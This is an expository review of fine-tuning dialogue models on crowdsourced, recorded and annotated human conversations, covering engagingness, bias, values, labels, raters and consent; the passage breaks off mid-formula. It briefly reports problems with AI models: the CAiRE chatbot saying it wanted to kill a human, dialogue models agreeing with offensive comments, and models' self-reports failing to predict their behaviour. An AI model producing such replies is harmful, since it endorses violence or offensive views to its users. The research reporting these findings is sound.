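# Fine-tuning dialogue models on annotated human conversations: engagingness, bias and values

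## Background: what is trained and what it is meant to change

A dialogue model is a language model that produces the next reply in a conversation. Developers usually first train a neural network on a very large body of text, then train it further on a much smaller set of conversations picked for the qualities they want. In the original form of this second stage, people wrote or spoke both sides of every conversation, and the collectors annotated the conversations with a persona for each speaker, the emotion behind a story, a rating of quality or safety, or a social norm that applies. Developers hope this produces a model that people enjoy talking to and whose replies are less toxic, less biased and closer to human values.

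### From next-token prediction to a conversation partner

Pre-training teaches the network only to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. After training on enough text, the network can assign a probability to every possible next token, given any opening. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the result as an approximation to the distribution of language given its context, rather than a table of ready-made answers. A separate procedure, decoding, turns these probabilities into a reply. It may choose the most likely token each time or draw at random from the more likely ones, then add that token to the text and repeat. The choice of decoding rule can therefore make the same network sound flat or lively.

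A pre-trained model, also called a base model, has no fixed role in a conversation. It may continue a question with an answer, another question or a joke from a third speaker, if these tend to follow questions in its training text. Supervised fine-tuning narrows this range by training the model on chosen conversations, still with next-token prediction. The developer cuts each conversation after every turn, treats the turns so far as input and the next turn as the target, and adjusts the network's weights to make the target replies more probable. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, obtained 76,052 training examples in this way from 11,118 short dialogues about daily life, in which people had written both sides. Many developers then add preference optimisation, which trains on pairs or rankings of replies and makes the preferred ones more likely.

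It is tempting to picture these later stages as a politeness filter over a neutral core. Lin rejects the picture on two grounds. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so there is no separate layer to lift off. And the core was never neutral, because the pre-training text already carries the norms and omissions of the people who wrote it. (A safety classifier that screens replies from outside the model really is a filter, and developers can remove it without retraining anything.)

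### What forum threads teach

Forums provide large amounts of conversation at almost no cost. For the chatbot BlenderBot, a team at Facebook pre-trained models on 1.5 billion comments from the forum site Reddit, teaching each model to produce a comment from the thread above it. But Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* that these are group discussions. Commenters address a crowd and can leave after one remark, so they don't have to remember what a particular partner said or ask questions to keep that partner talking.

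Dullness is an older complaint, and it comes partly from the arithmetic of likelihood. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a network directly on 20 million pairs of film-subtitle lines, with no general pre-training. For the question "How old are you?" its top-ranked reply was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79; "Twenty-five" came in at −1.64. A vague reply fits almost any message. Specific replies have to share the remaining probability among themselves, since one film character is eight and another is twenty-five. The proposed remedy was to score a reply $r$ to a message $m$ by

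$$\log p(r \mid m) - \lambda \log p(r),$$

which takes away credit for being likely whatever the message was, with $\lambda$ setting how much. A version that penalised only the opening words raised the number of distinct two-word sequences per generated word from 0.107 to 0.175 on Twitter messages. Better training settings help too. In *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity* (2020), reasonable baseline models preferred "I don't know" to the real reply most of the time, and tuning the settings brought this below 5%. So curated conversations are one cure for dull replies among several.

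A model's habit of copying toxic language is harder to remove by fine-tuning. Roller and colleagues ran a safety classifier over replies from a small model (90 million parameters) trained only on Reddit. In Reddit threads, the classifier flagged 17.8% of the model's replies, close to the 18.5% it flagged among the human ones. The model carried this habit into friendly chats between crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, who were told not to use toxic language. There the classifier flagged 12.1% of the model's replies and 3.8% of the human ones. The team notes that cleaning the training text would not fully solve this, because models also tend to copy whatever context a user gives them.

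A reply can be harmful without containing rude words, for example by agreeing with an offensive comment. *Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) had crowdworkers annotate 2,000 Reddit threads and found that 42% of human replies to offensive comments agreed with them, compared with 13% of replies to harmless comments. Their guess is that users who dislike an offensive comment mostly scroll past it, so the replies come from those who sympathise. Two models of the time, DialoGPT and GPT-3, were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a harmless one.

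### Who wrote each side

"Trained on conversations" can describe three quite different kinds of data:

- In a human-human conversation, people wrote or spoke both sides. Recorded phone calls belong here, and so do typed chats between crowdworkers.
- In a human-model conversation, a person talks to a model. WildChat, a widely used collection of real chatbot sessions, is of this kind.
- In an AI-written conversation, a model produced both sides, sometimes playing the user as well as the assistant.

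The difference matters most for the replies, since supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce them. A model fine-tuned on WildChat learns from human questions and another model's answers. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that a small Llama 3 model became much more neutral about immigration after fine-tuning on WildChat. The average probability of a neutral reply rose by 0.38, compared with 0.01 after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of AI-written instructions and answers. This is probably because GPT-3.5, which wrote the WildChat answers, tended to avoid taking sides. Such results show that fine-tuning can change a model's positions, but the new positions came from another model.

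Users also write differently to chatbots than to people. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) used an AI model to score customers' messages and found that those sent to human agents were 14.5% more polite and 5.3% more grammatical than those sent to chatbots, but no more informative. The practical effect seems modest. When they trained a model on 13,000 human-human messages to recognise what customers wanted, adding terser and more formal rewrites of those messages to the training data improved its accuracy on chatbot traffic by 2.9%. AI-simulated users err in the opposite direction, towards too much politeness. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found that they were polite in every conversation, while real users were not.

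Some training data is only partly human-human conversation. For the first ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had human trainers play both the user and the assistant, but the trainers could draw on replies suggested by a model. When playing the assistant, they also wrote as a helpful assistant rather than as people talk to a friend, and a model trained on these conversations learns that role.

### Engagingness, bias and values

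Engagingness is how much people want to keep talking to a model, as measured by their own judgement or their behaviour. To measure it, Roller and colleagues showed evaluators two complete conversations and asked, "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" They asked separately which speaker sounded more human, because earlier work had shown that the two questions measure different things. A conversation can also be hard to leave without being good. In *LaMDA*, the paper on Google's dialogue model of that name, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers label replies as interesting if they were witty, insightful or likely to arouse curiosity. They deliberately kept this label separate from the model's ability to keep users interacting.

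Bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or describes people according to the group they belong to. It overlaps with toxicity, but either can occur without the other, since a model can insult everyone equally or politely give women worse career advice. Word lists detect little of either. Baheti and colleagues found profanity in only 3.35% of the DialoGPT replies that annotators judged offensive, compared with 66.47% for Reddit users.

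Style covers tone, length, format and stock phrases. Stance is the position a reply takes on a value-laden question: support, neutral or oppose. Bhatia and colleagues make this measurable. For a topic $T$, such as immigration, they put many questions $x$ to a model $\theta$, collect several replies $y$ to each, and have another model estimate the probability of each stance $s$. The model's value on the topic is the average,

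$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,\big],$$

a set of three numbers that add up to one. Two models can differ completely in style and have the same $v_\theta(T)$.

That is still a thin notion of a value, since it covers only answers to one kind of question at one moment. An internalised value shapes behaviour across unfamiliar situations and survives later training. Asking a model whether it holds such a value is close to useless. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that when models were given only a description of a situation, their statements about their own behaviour correlated with what they did at +0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With more specific questions the correlation rose to +0.24, but other models' answers about themselves predicted the model's behaviour better, at +0.35. The models' answers seem to reflect a general theory of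 how AI systems behave and very little knowledge of themselves. Researchers therefore have to test behaviour to find out whether a model has internalised a value, and the tests need to answer three questions.

Fine-tuning can make a model's replies less offensive while making the model agree with offensive comments more often. Baheti and colleagues fine-tuned DialoGPT on human-written Reddit replies that their classifier rated safe, then tested it on 500 threads ending in an offensive comment. Offensive replies fell from 29.6% to 16.0%, but agreement with the offensive comment rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. The stance classifier was not very accurate, so the exact figures are uncertain, but human annotators found a similar pattern in BlenderBot, which was fine-tuned mostly on friendly conversations between crowdworkers. Of the four models compared, BlenderBot was the least offensive and agreed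 the most, often opening with phrases like "I know right?" When the DialoGPT fine-tuning data was both safe and neutral in stance, agreement dropped to 9.0%, so the problem was at least partly that the safety labels did not cover stance.

A model trained to decline insults may do so only in the kind of chat it trained on. Its behaviour may also change in ways nobody trained for. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examines both possibilities across 66 values, by fine-tuning on one value and measuring behaviour on others left out of the training. The model's internal activity while applying a value predicted these side effects better than a written description of the value did. A developer who guesses from a list of values which ones will change together is therefore using the less accurate method.

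Values learned in fine-tuning may not last through further training, because developers rarely stop at one round and later rounds alter the same weights. The evidence is mixed. Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning largely set a model's stances and that ordinary preference optimisation afterwards did little to change them. But the preferred and rejected replies in standard preference data often take nearly the same position, so the later training put little pressure on those stances. When the researchers built pairs that differed in values, stances could shift again. Lin cites a case outside the laboratory in which independent groups fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model, on factual answers to politically suppressed questions. Its political refusals declined, while its reasoning ability held up. If a later round of training doesn't bear on a value, the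 value's survival is weak evidence that it will last.

### From scraped chat to instruction data

Early neural dialogue models learned from existing dialogue. *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) lists film scripts, subtitles and microblogs among the sources, and argues that film dialogue, though artificial, keeps many features of natural speech and is less garbled. From about 2018, researchers increasingly commissioned new conversations, paying pairs of crowdworkers to chat in character, console each other or discuss a topic in depth. BlenderBot (2020) was pre-trained on Reddit and fine-tuned on several of these collections.

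By 2022, the labels had become as important as the conversations. For LaMDA, the data came from crowdworkers talking to the model itself, while others rated its replies for quality and safety. ChatGPT followed that November, and its method became the main approach. Models are first fine-tuned on written demonstrations, called instruction data, and then trained on ranked replies, called preference data. Much of this data now contains model-written replies.

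Conversations between people are still used as training data when the goal is for a model to resemble people. Gandhi and colleagues wanted a model that predicts what a person would say next. Two human annotators preferred the model's reply to the real one 36.5% of the time before fine-tuning and 47.25% after supervised fine-tuning on human-human dialogues, where 50% would mean no preference. Training the model to score well with an AI judge instead produced wordy, over-accommodating replies that won no comparisons. The judge was a small model that scored similarity to the real reply, so a better judge might work. *HAL* (2026) also uses an AI judge to make models more human-like, with preference optimisation on 7,175 pairs of dialogues ranked by GPT-5.

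Fine-tuning is also used to simulate conversations. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) describes a small model fine-tuned on transcripts of real children talking with adults. The dialogues it generated matched the natural rates of sentence fragments and commands, which other synthetic dialogue had failed to match.

Human recordings may be hardest to replace in speech. People talk over each other and murmur "mm-hm" while listening, and text contains almost none of this. *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System* (2025) used 344 hours of two-person recordings, with one channel per speaker, to teach a model these habits. *PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) added 7,303 recorded human conversations, annotated with prompts by an AI model, to the AI-written dialogues used to train its speech model. The released version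 made more listening noises, but the team had also changed the synthetic voices, so the recordings may not be the only cause. Such recordings are scarce, so *DuplexCascade* (2026) used 50,000 AI-written text dialogues and added simulated pauses and interruptions.

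## Choosing conversations and labelling them

Ordinary private conversations would be the most natural training data, but developers can rarely get them. *When Crowd Meets Persona* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes two difficulties in building a Korean chat corpus. Because of privacy, collectors must create dialogues rather than obtain existing ones, and people who chat for pay may not behave as they do in real life. Much of what a model learns depends on how collectors handle these problems.

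### Four crowdsourced collections

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at Facebook and their collaborators paid crowdworkers to type four sets of conversations, which were later used to train chatbots such as BlenderBot. People wrote both sides of the conversations in all four sets, with a small qualification for Blended Skill Talk.

*Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) introduced PersonaChat. Workers first invented 1,155 personas of at least five short sentences each, such as "I am a vegetarian" and "I like swimming". The researchers then paired other workers at random, gave each a persona that the partner could not see, and asked them only to chat naturally and get to know each other. Workers in a first trial talked too much about themselves, so the researchers added an instruction to ask questions as well as answer them. The workers produced 10,907 dialogues,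 with each message limited to 15 words. ConvAI2 is an extended version of the dataset prepared for a 2018 competition.

Zhang and colleagues trained models on these dialogues and had workers chat with them in the same set-up, without telling the workers that their partner was a model. These models scored between 3.13 and 3.88 on a five-point scale for engagingness, compared with 1.75 to 2.22 for models trained on Twitter or film subtitles and 4.25 for human partners. The test somewhat favoured PersonaChat because it recreated the situation in which the workers had produced the data.

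The personas themselves did not make the models more engaging. The highest-scoring model was a retrieval model, which picks a reply from the training conversations instead of writing one. Its engagingness score was 3.88 without a persona and 3.50 with one. With 100 dialogues per version, that drop is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably more than noise. The rise in rated consistency, from 3.36 to 3.44, could easily be noise. But the persona did make the model recognisable, as partners picked the right persona out of two candidates 81% of the time, up from 59% without it.

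To build Empathetic Dialogues, Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018, *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*) had each worker choose an emotion word, describe a time when they had felt that way, and then tell the story to a partner. The partner saw neither the word nor the description and had to work out the feeling from the chat. Workers chose from 32 emotions, and the researchers steered them towards the ones chosen least often so that a model would also learn to handle rarer feelings. The 810 workers, all in the United States, produced 24,850 conversations, averaging just over four messages each.

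Raters then judged, from 1 to 5, whether a model's replies showed understanding of the speaker's feelings. A model that writes its own replies scored 2.31 after pre-training on Reddit and 3.25 after fine-tuning on the new conversations, while the human listeners' replies scored 4.19. Relevance rose even more, from 2.21 to 3.33, so some of the gain in empathy may have come from replies being on topic. For a retrieval model, much of the gain seems to have come from the human sentences themselves. Its empathy score rose from 2.82 to 3.45, without further training, when the researchers replaced the Reddit comments it could choose from with replies from Empathetic Dialogues. Fine-tuning added another 0.31.

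*Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller et al., 2018) gave the two speakers unequal roles. The apprentice was a curious learner who wanted to discuss a topic in depth. Before each reply, the wizard saw paragraphs from Wikipedia and selected the sentence the reply would draw on, or "no sentence used". Wizards were told to be fun and not to parrot the text. They chose "no sentence used" only 6.2% of the time, so nearly every wizard turn in the 22,311 dialogues is labelled with its source sentence.

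Workers who chatted with the resulting models rated how much they liked the conversation. On topics that appeared in training, access to Wikipedia raised the score of a generative model, which writes its own replies, from 2.11 to 2.92. It made no significant difference to a retrieval model (3.33 without, 3.43 with), and human partners scored 4.13. The generative model's replies also shared far more words with the topic's Wikipedia page than people's did, scoring 30.0 against 11.1 on a 100-point measure of overlap. In a chat about showerheads, for example, it wrote that "the ancient greeks were the first people to have showers".

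### Guided and unguided speakers

A model trained on one of these collections tends to have one kind of conversation. *Can You Put it All Together* (Smith, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) introduced Blended Skill Talk, a collection meant to combine all three kinds in a single chat. Each worker received two persona sentences, and each pair of workers continued a conversation from two opening messages taken from one of the earlier collections. At every turn, the guided speaker saw three suggested replies from models trained on ConvAI2, Empathetic Dialogues and Wizard of Wikipedia, and could use one, edit it or ignore them all, while the unguided speaker wrote without suggestions. The researchers hoped the suggestions would keep workers from being too generic or getting stuck in one mode, such as swapping facts.

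Guided speakers used a suggestion in 20.5% of their turns, so about one in ten messages in the finished data began as text selected by a model. The suggestions came from retrieval models, so even these messages were sentences an earlier worker had written for a different conversation. The suggestions also influenced the unguided speaker, who continued in the same mode after a guided turn 46.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance.

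Blended Skill Talk is small, with 4,819 training conversations, but it improved the models. Workers rated how much they would like a long conversation with each one. Models trained on a single earlier collection scored between 2.6 and 3.0, one trained only on Blended Skill Talk scored 3.3, and one trained on the three earlier collections and then on Blended Skill Talk scored 3.6. The margins of error are 0.2 to 0.3, so the ranking among the best models is uncertain. Workers could also barely distinguish some of the skills. They rated the model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia 3.3 for knowledge and the model trained on Empathetic Dialogues 3.4.

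*BotsTalk* (2022) automated this method. Models wrote both sides of 300,000 dialogues that blend the same skills, about sixty times as many as in the original training set, and a classifier, rather than a person, labelled the skill each message shows.

### What the set-up does to the talk

Two strangers who are each given a persona, a few invented facts about themselves, will spend much of their conversation trading those facts. Zhang and colleagues tested models on picking the real next message out of 20 candidates. One model was right 34.9% of the time with no persona and 29.1% of the time when given the partner's persona. The researchers believe this is because most speakers focused on their own interests.

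Workers also bring up persona facts where they don't belong, and a model trained on such exchanges learns to change the subject to itself. In a sample conversation about video games from Blended Skill Talk, one worker's persona has green eyes and cat-eye glasses. When the talk turns to football, the worker regrets that the glasses would break, and two messages later writes, "I have to show off my beautiful green eyes somehow."

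Hobbies dominate partly because three of the four collections draw on the same thousand or so character sketches, the PersonaChat personas. Dinan and colleagues took their topics from these personas by matching sentences to Wikipedia pages ("Ariel is my favorite princess" led to *The Little Mermaid*). Smith and colleagues reused the ConvAI2 personas, which came from PersonaChat.

Workers copy wording from their personas even when told not to, which lets a model score well by matching words. Zhang and colleagues had a second group of workers rewrite every persona, so that "I like basketball" might become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan". The same model picked the right message 51.1% of the time with the original personas and 35.1% with the rewritten ones, almost the same as with no persona.

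The mere presence of a label can skew a model's replies. One retrieval model was trained on three collections of conversations, but only those in ConvAI2 came with personas, so it learned to treat any persona as a cue for small talk. When Smith and colleagues tested it on Blended Skill Talk, where every speaker has a persona, it took 64.4% of its replies from ConvAI2. Adding a persona and a topic to every training conversation cut this to 38.9%.

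All four collections also consist of short first meetings. Cho and colleagues point to Multi-Session Chat, in which crowdworkers resumed a conversation after gaps of seven hours to seven days. Models trained on it wrote more coherent messages, but better memory alone did not make users find them more engaging. For their own corpus, Cho and colleagues tried something closer to a lasting acquaintance. They interviewed and hired a small group of actors, who each designed a character, such as a hungry sloth, and played it with many users. Users chose whom to write to, and the actors' job was to keep the conversation going.

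Some datasets contain dialogues that resemble everyday conversation but never took place. DailyDialog, a widely used example, comes from websites where learners practise English. Cho and colleagues find it more formal than social media and lacking in personality. Rashkin and colleagues report that only about 5% of its messages carry an emotion label other than "none" or "happy". Although people wrote both sides of each dialogue, a model trained on DailyDialog learns something close to textbook dialogue.

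### Recorded calls

Recordings capture how people talk when they aren't composing each message. Switchboard, from the early 1990s, holds about 2,500 telephone conversations between 500 speakers across the United States, on topics set in advance. Fisher, published in 2004, also contains two-person calls. CANDOR is newer and uses video. According to *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion*, it has 1,656 conversations from 1,456 people in the United States, whom the researchers matched with strangers at random between January and November 2020. The calls last 31 minutes on average.

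CANDOR's instructions resemble PersonaChat's, but the speakers appear as themselves. The researchers told them to "talk about whatever you like" and to imagine that they had just met someone at a social event. Afterwards both people filled in questionnaires about the conversation and their partner, as *The Relationship Between Surprisal and Prosodic Prominence in Conversation Reflects Intelligibility‐Oriented Pressures* describes. A trainer could use these answers as quality labels from the speakers themselves, whereas most datasets rely on workers who rate a model. The partners are still strangers, though. More than half of the participants came back for another call, but each time with someone new.

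Besides PersonaPlex, at least two recent speech models train on recordings of this sort:

- J-Moshi, the Japanese model from *Towards a Japanese Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue System*, used only 16 hours of telephone calls out of 344. Most of the rest was recorded over Zoom, including 115 hours of people playing travel agents and customers and 148 hours of casual chat among 32 speakers.
- *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines Fisher with a newer corpus called Seamless. Fisher is closer to two equals chatting, while Seamless has more conversations in which one person asks and the other answers, as with an assistant.

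Because recordings are scarce, some researchers have turned to podcasts. In *DuplexChat*, Nakata, Saito and Saruwatari (2026) built software that downloads public podcasts, finds stretches with two speakers and separates the voices into individual channels. This gave them 282,634 hours of English and 132,723 hours of Japanese, hundreds of times more than J-Moshi's recordings. The turn-taking resembles that of ordinary human dialogue. But podcast hosts, like Reddit commenters, are talking for an audience, and a model may learn to talk like people trying to entertain listeners.

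### Counselling dialogues

Developers of therapy chatbots look for conversations led by someone with training, because a friendly stranger is the wrong example for these chatbots to imitate. The developers of Therabot fine-tuned two openly available models, Falcon-7B and LLaMA 2-70B. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of such systems, describes the training data as expert-curated transcripts of cognitive behavioural therapy sessions, which work on the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. "Curated" could mean that experts picked good sessions, corrected them or wrote model answers. The chatbot would learn different things in each case, because real sessions contain hesitations, dead ends and therapists' mistakes, while written ones contain what an expert thinks should happen.

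Other developers had much less data. The review mentions DrBot, a version of DialoGPT fine-tuned on 7,000 lines of therapy transcripts, and TeaBot, which used 240 examples of distorted thinking that psychology students drew from the therapy literature. A generative version of Woebot used common questions and a private catalogue of earlier users' conversations, which were between a human and a model, unlike a therapist's sessions. Two other systems used web-scraped and synthetic text.

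Expert dialogues differ from crowdwork in aim as well as quality. PersonaChat workers had to keep a conversation going and get to know each other. A therapist may need to stay on an uncomfortable subject, disagree with a client or end the session. A model trained only on pleasant chats has few examples of this to learn from.

### One exchange, four labels

An invented exchange shows what annotation adds. Dana writes that her brother took her car without asking and scraped the door, and that she is going to tell his boss he drinks. Her conversation partner, Sam, replies, "Oh no, I'd be furious too. I fix up old cars, and a scrape like that often polishes out. Maybe talk to him before you bring his job into it?"

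| Label | What it might say here | What the trainer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Sam: "I fix up old cars. I have two sisters." | Put the description in front of the conversation during training, then swap in another to get a different character |
| Emotion | Dana: "furious" | Find feelings that are missing from the data, and compare how well the model responds to anger and to grief |
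| Reply quality | Sam's reply: 4 out of 5 | Drop weak replies before supervised fine-tuning, or pair this reply with a worse one for preference optimisation |
| Social norm | "You shouldn't put someone's job at risk over a family quarrel." | Train the model to take the norm into account, and search for replies that break it |

A reply can satisfy one label and fail another. "Ha, do it, he deserves it!" matches Dana's mood and might get a 4 for quality from someone who enjoys a lively chat, but it breaks the norm. This is one reason LaMDA's developers had quality and safety rated separately, and why norm datasets such as ProsocialDialog exist. Training on personas also teaches a model to present itself as human, for example by saying it fixes up old cars.

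Developers have to test how much a label helps. When Rashkin and colleagues put a predicted emotion word in front of the text, the empathy score of a small retrieval model fell from 3.76 to 3.44, while that of a larger one rose from 3.71 to 3.93. A predicted topic word raised the larger model's score to 4.03, so the gain may not have come from the label's emotional content. In the published experiments, the emotion labels were more clearly useful for collecting a balanced set of stories than for guiding a model's replies.

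### Raters and their norms

In the evaluations of PersonaChat and Wizard of Wikipedia, the standard deviation of the engagingness ratings was mostly between 1.0 and 1.4 points on a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues note that this variation obscures differences between models. Each worker rated only their own conversation, so the variation doesn't measure how much raters would disagree about the same one. Some conversations may have been better than others, or some workers may have been stricter.

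To separate the two, several people have to label the same item. Raw agreement is a poor guide even then, because raters often agree by chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. Suppose two raters each call 90% of replies safe and agree on 88% of them. Chance alone would give $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, so $\kappa$ is only 0.33. The raters agree about most of the harmless replies and much less about which ones are unsafe, which is what the trainer wanted to know.

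Prolific annotators are also a risk, because a model can learn their habits instead of the skill. Smith and colleagues had 123 workers label the messages in over 700 conversations as showing knowledge, empathy, a personal situation or personal background. Each worker could label at most ten conversations. They also kept the people who wrote the training conversations out of the test set. Rashkin and colleagues capped the most active workers at 100 conversations, but only after collecting the first 10,000 or so. The median worker contributed 8 conversations and the mean was 61, so a few people wrote a large part of the data.

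Annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong. If Dana's brother drives a lorry for a living, one annotator could reasonably write that she ought to report his drinking, and another could reasonably disagree. A majority vote reduces such a split to a single norm. That norm depends on who takes part, and everyone who took part in Empathetic Dialogues was a crowdworker in the United States.

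The rules for collecting conversations also contain norms, which apply before anyone labels anything. Cho and colleagues told their speakers to be polite, leave out political opinions, and avoid insults, which they defined to include sarcasm. Smith and colleagues threw out conversations in which a safety classifier flagged a message, so the standard of safety built into an earlier model determined which human conversations were kept. These precautions are sensible, but they remove most of the moments that reveal people's values. A model trained on the remaining conversations can learn courtesy, but it will have far fewer examples of how to hold a position on immigration or answer someone who says something cruel.

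### Consent and privacy

Invented personas help protect the workers' privacy, and Zhang and colleagues also told workers not to use personal information. In a small experiment, a simple word-matching program could identify a person's assigned persona from their messages with 94.3% accuracy. If the personas were real biographies, the same program could be used to recognise people. Empathetic Dialogues offers less protection, since workers were asked to describe episodes from their own lives and anyone can download the dataset.

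Cho and colleagues criticise Switchboard, arguing that collecting conversations from telephone lines invites privacy and licensing problems, whether or not the callers consented. The callers must have known about the project, since they talked on assigned topics, but it is less clear what they agreed to, because few people in 1992 could have foreseen a chatbot that learns to talk from their calls. Later collectors have asked for consent more carefully. *Pink noise in dyads’ semantic similarity trajectories predicts conversation enjoyment* reports that CANDOR's participants consented both before and after taking part. The second consent matters because people cannot know in advance what they will tell a stranger.

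Before recording, each of the 41 participants in the Freiburg Multimodal Interaction Corpus stated which of their data researchers could use and for which purposes, according to *The effect of gesture expressivity on emotional resonance in storytelling interaction*. A speaker can then allow linguists to study a transcript without allowing a company to copy their voice. But the corpus contains only 30 hours of talk. Podcasts supply thousands of times as much because nobody has to ask each speaker, though publishing a programme doesn't imply agreement to its use in training a speech model.

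### What is available in 2026

The largest open inventory of such data is in *ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to behave like people rather than assistants. It combines 62 public datasets in one format, totalling 21.4 million interactions and about 10 billion tokens. The sources are of four kinds: human-human conversation and text, human-AI conversation, preference and behavioural data, and AI-written dialogue.

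Commissioned and recorded conversations make up a tiny share of the training examples. Empathetic Dialogues supplies 45,871, DailyDialog 24,448 and Switchboard 4,487, while the chatbot sessions in WildChat supply 165,346. More than four-fifths of the examples come from two sources, a collection about personal preferences called AlignX and a set of responses from social-science experiments. The team compensated by sampling AlignX at 0.03 times its natural rate during training and the smallest source at more than five times its natural rate.

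Most of the older collections lack personas, so an AI model (GPT-5.4 mini) wrote them afterwards. It described each speaker's role, goal and way of talking from only the first 60% of a conversation, so that the description wouldn't give away the outcome. When the team trained a small model without these descriptions, its perplexity on human messages was 13% higher. That model was at a disadvantage because the test conversations included descriptions, but a developer who wants to set a persona would face the same situation. Even conversations written entirely by people now have partly AI-written labels.

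Training on the corpus made an 8-billion-parameter base model much better at imitating people, raising its average over 23 tests from 26.9 to 41.1. Reinforcement learning aimed at the individual tests brought the same base model to 63.8 without the corpus and 64.6 with it. AI judges graded many of these tests, so a high score partly reflects the judges' preferences. Still, the corpus seems to add little to this average once developers can reward the specific behaviour they want.

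Large datasets can still represent some groups of people much better than others. Zhou and colleagues searched the persona descriptions for sample job titles from every major occupational group. They found 90% to 100% of the titles in law, education and computing, but 18% in personal care and 29% in healthcare support. They also filtered out toxic text and personal information, and describe most of what remains as "performed" behaviour, written for an audience.

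## Training on the conversations and using the labels

Supervised fine-tuning transfers the qualities of a set of conversations to a network's weights through one number, the loss. The training software calculates the loss for a small batch of examples, adjusts the weights slightly to lower it, and moves on to the next batch. The model learns whatever lowers the loss, which is much narrower than what the developer wants.

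### The loss over reply tokens

Take a context $x$ (a persona, if there is one, plus the conversation so far) and a reply $y$ of $n$ tokens that a person wrote. The mean loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the person's next token after the context and the person's earlier tokens. During training the model always continues from the human's words, even where it would have written something else.

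Suppose someone writes that she has failed her driving test, and the human reply is "Oh no!", counted here as three tokens.

| Token | Probability before | −log | Probability after | −log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| no | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| ! | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Mean loss | | 1.54 | | 0.88 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss, so it falls from 4.6 to 2.4. That is roughly the difference between choosing among 4.6 equally likely tokens and choosing among 2.4. The probability of the whole reply rises from 1% to 7.2%.

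Perplexity drops similarly in real training. Roller and colleagues report that fine-tuning the largest BlenderBot model (9.4 billion parameters) lowered its average perplexity on the four crowdsourced collections from 12.95 to 8.59. The 2.7-billion-parameter version reached 8.98 after fine-tuning, so it predicted these conversations better than a model over three times its size that hadn't trained on them. Perplexities are only comparable between models that split text into the same tokens.

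Values affect training only through the choice of replies to imitate, because the formula has no term for kindness, honesty or fairness. If the person had replied "Ha, typical!", training would have made that reply more likely in the same way. A model can also imitate friendly replies very well without learning what a friendly person would refuse to say.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *CAiRE*, built a chatbot by taking a network pre-trained on about 7,000 unpublished books and training it on PersonaChat and then on Empathetic Dialogues, in which people wrote both sides. They also gave it a persona that included "i am a good friend of humans". After they released it to the public, more than 500 people used it in a week, and some reported unethical replies. When asked whether it would kill a human, it could answer "yes, I want!" The team attributes this to a lack of training data about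 inappropriate behaviour. A model is also likely to learn eager agreement from thousands of pleasant chats. The team let users rewrite bad replies and trained the chatbot to imitate the rewritten versions. They say this greatly reduced the problem, but they give no figures.

Low perplexity doesn't guarantee that people will like the replies. Roller and colleagues built a second version of BlenderBot that looks up a human-written message and passes it to the generator as a suggestion. At 2.7 billion parameters, adding this step raised perplexity on all four collections. An earlier system of the same design also had higher perplexity, but human evaluators preferred it.

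### Whose turns count

Developers normally want the model to learn only the assistant's side of a human-model conversation. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) multiplies each token's term in the loss by 1 if the token is in an assistant turn and by 0 if it is in a user turn. The user's words still serve as context. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two variants for long conversations. Developers can include every assistant turn in the loss, or include only the final one and split the conversation into several examples, so that each reply is the final turn of one example.

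Human-human conversations have no assistant, so the developer has to decide which speaker the model should imitate. In PersonaChat, either speaker will do. In Empathetic Dialogues, a model trained only on the storyteller's turns would learn to tell personal stories instead of responding to them.

Developers sometimes want a model that imitates the user instead of the assistant. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trained one on the users' turns in a large collection of human-model conversations. This worked better than telling an assistant model to play a user. Assistants also performed worse when they talked to the new simulator, probably because it behaved more like real users.

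A developer can also count both sides but give them different weights. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, used

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\Big[\lambda_p \sum_{\text{prompt}} \log p_\theta + \lambda_r \sum_{\text{reply}} \log p_\theta\Big],$$

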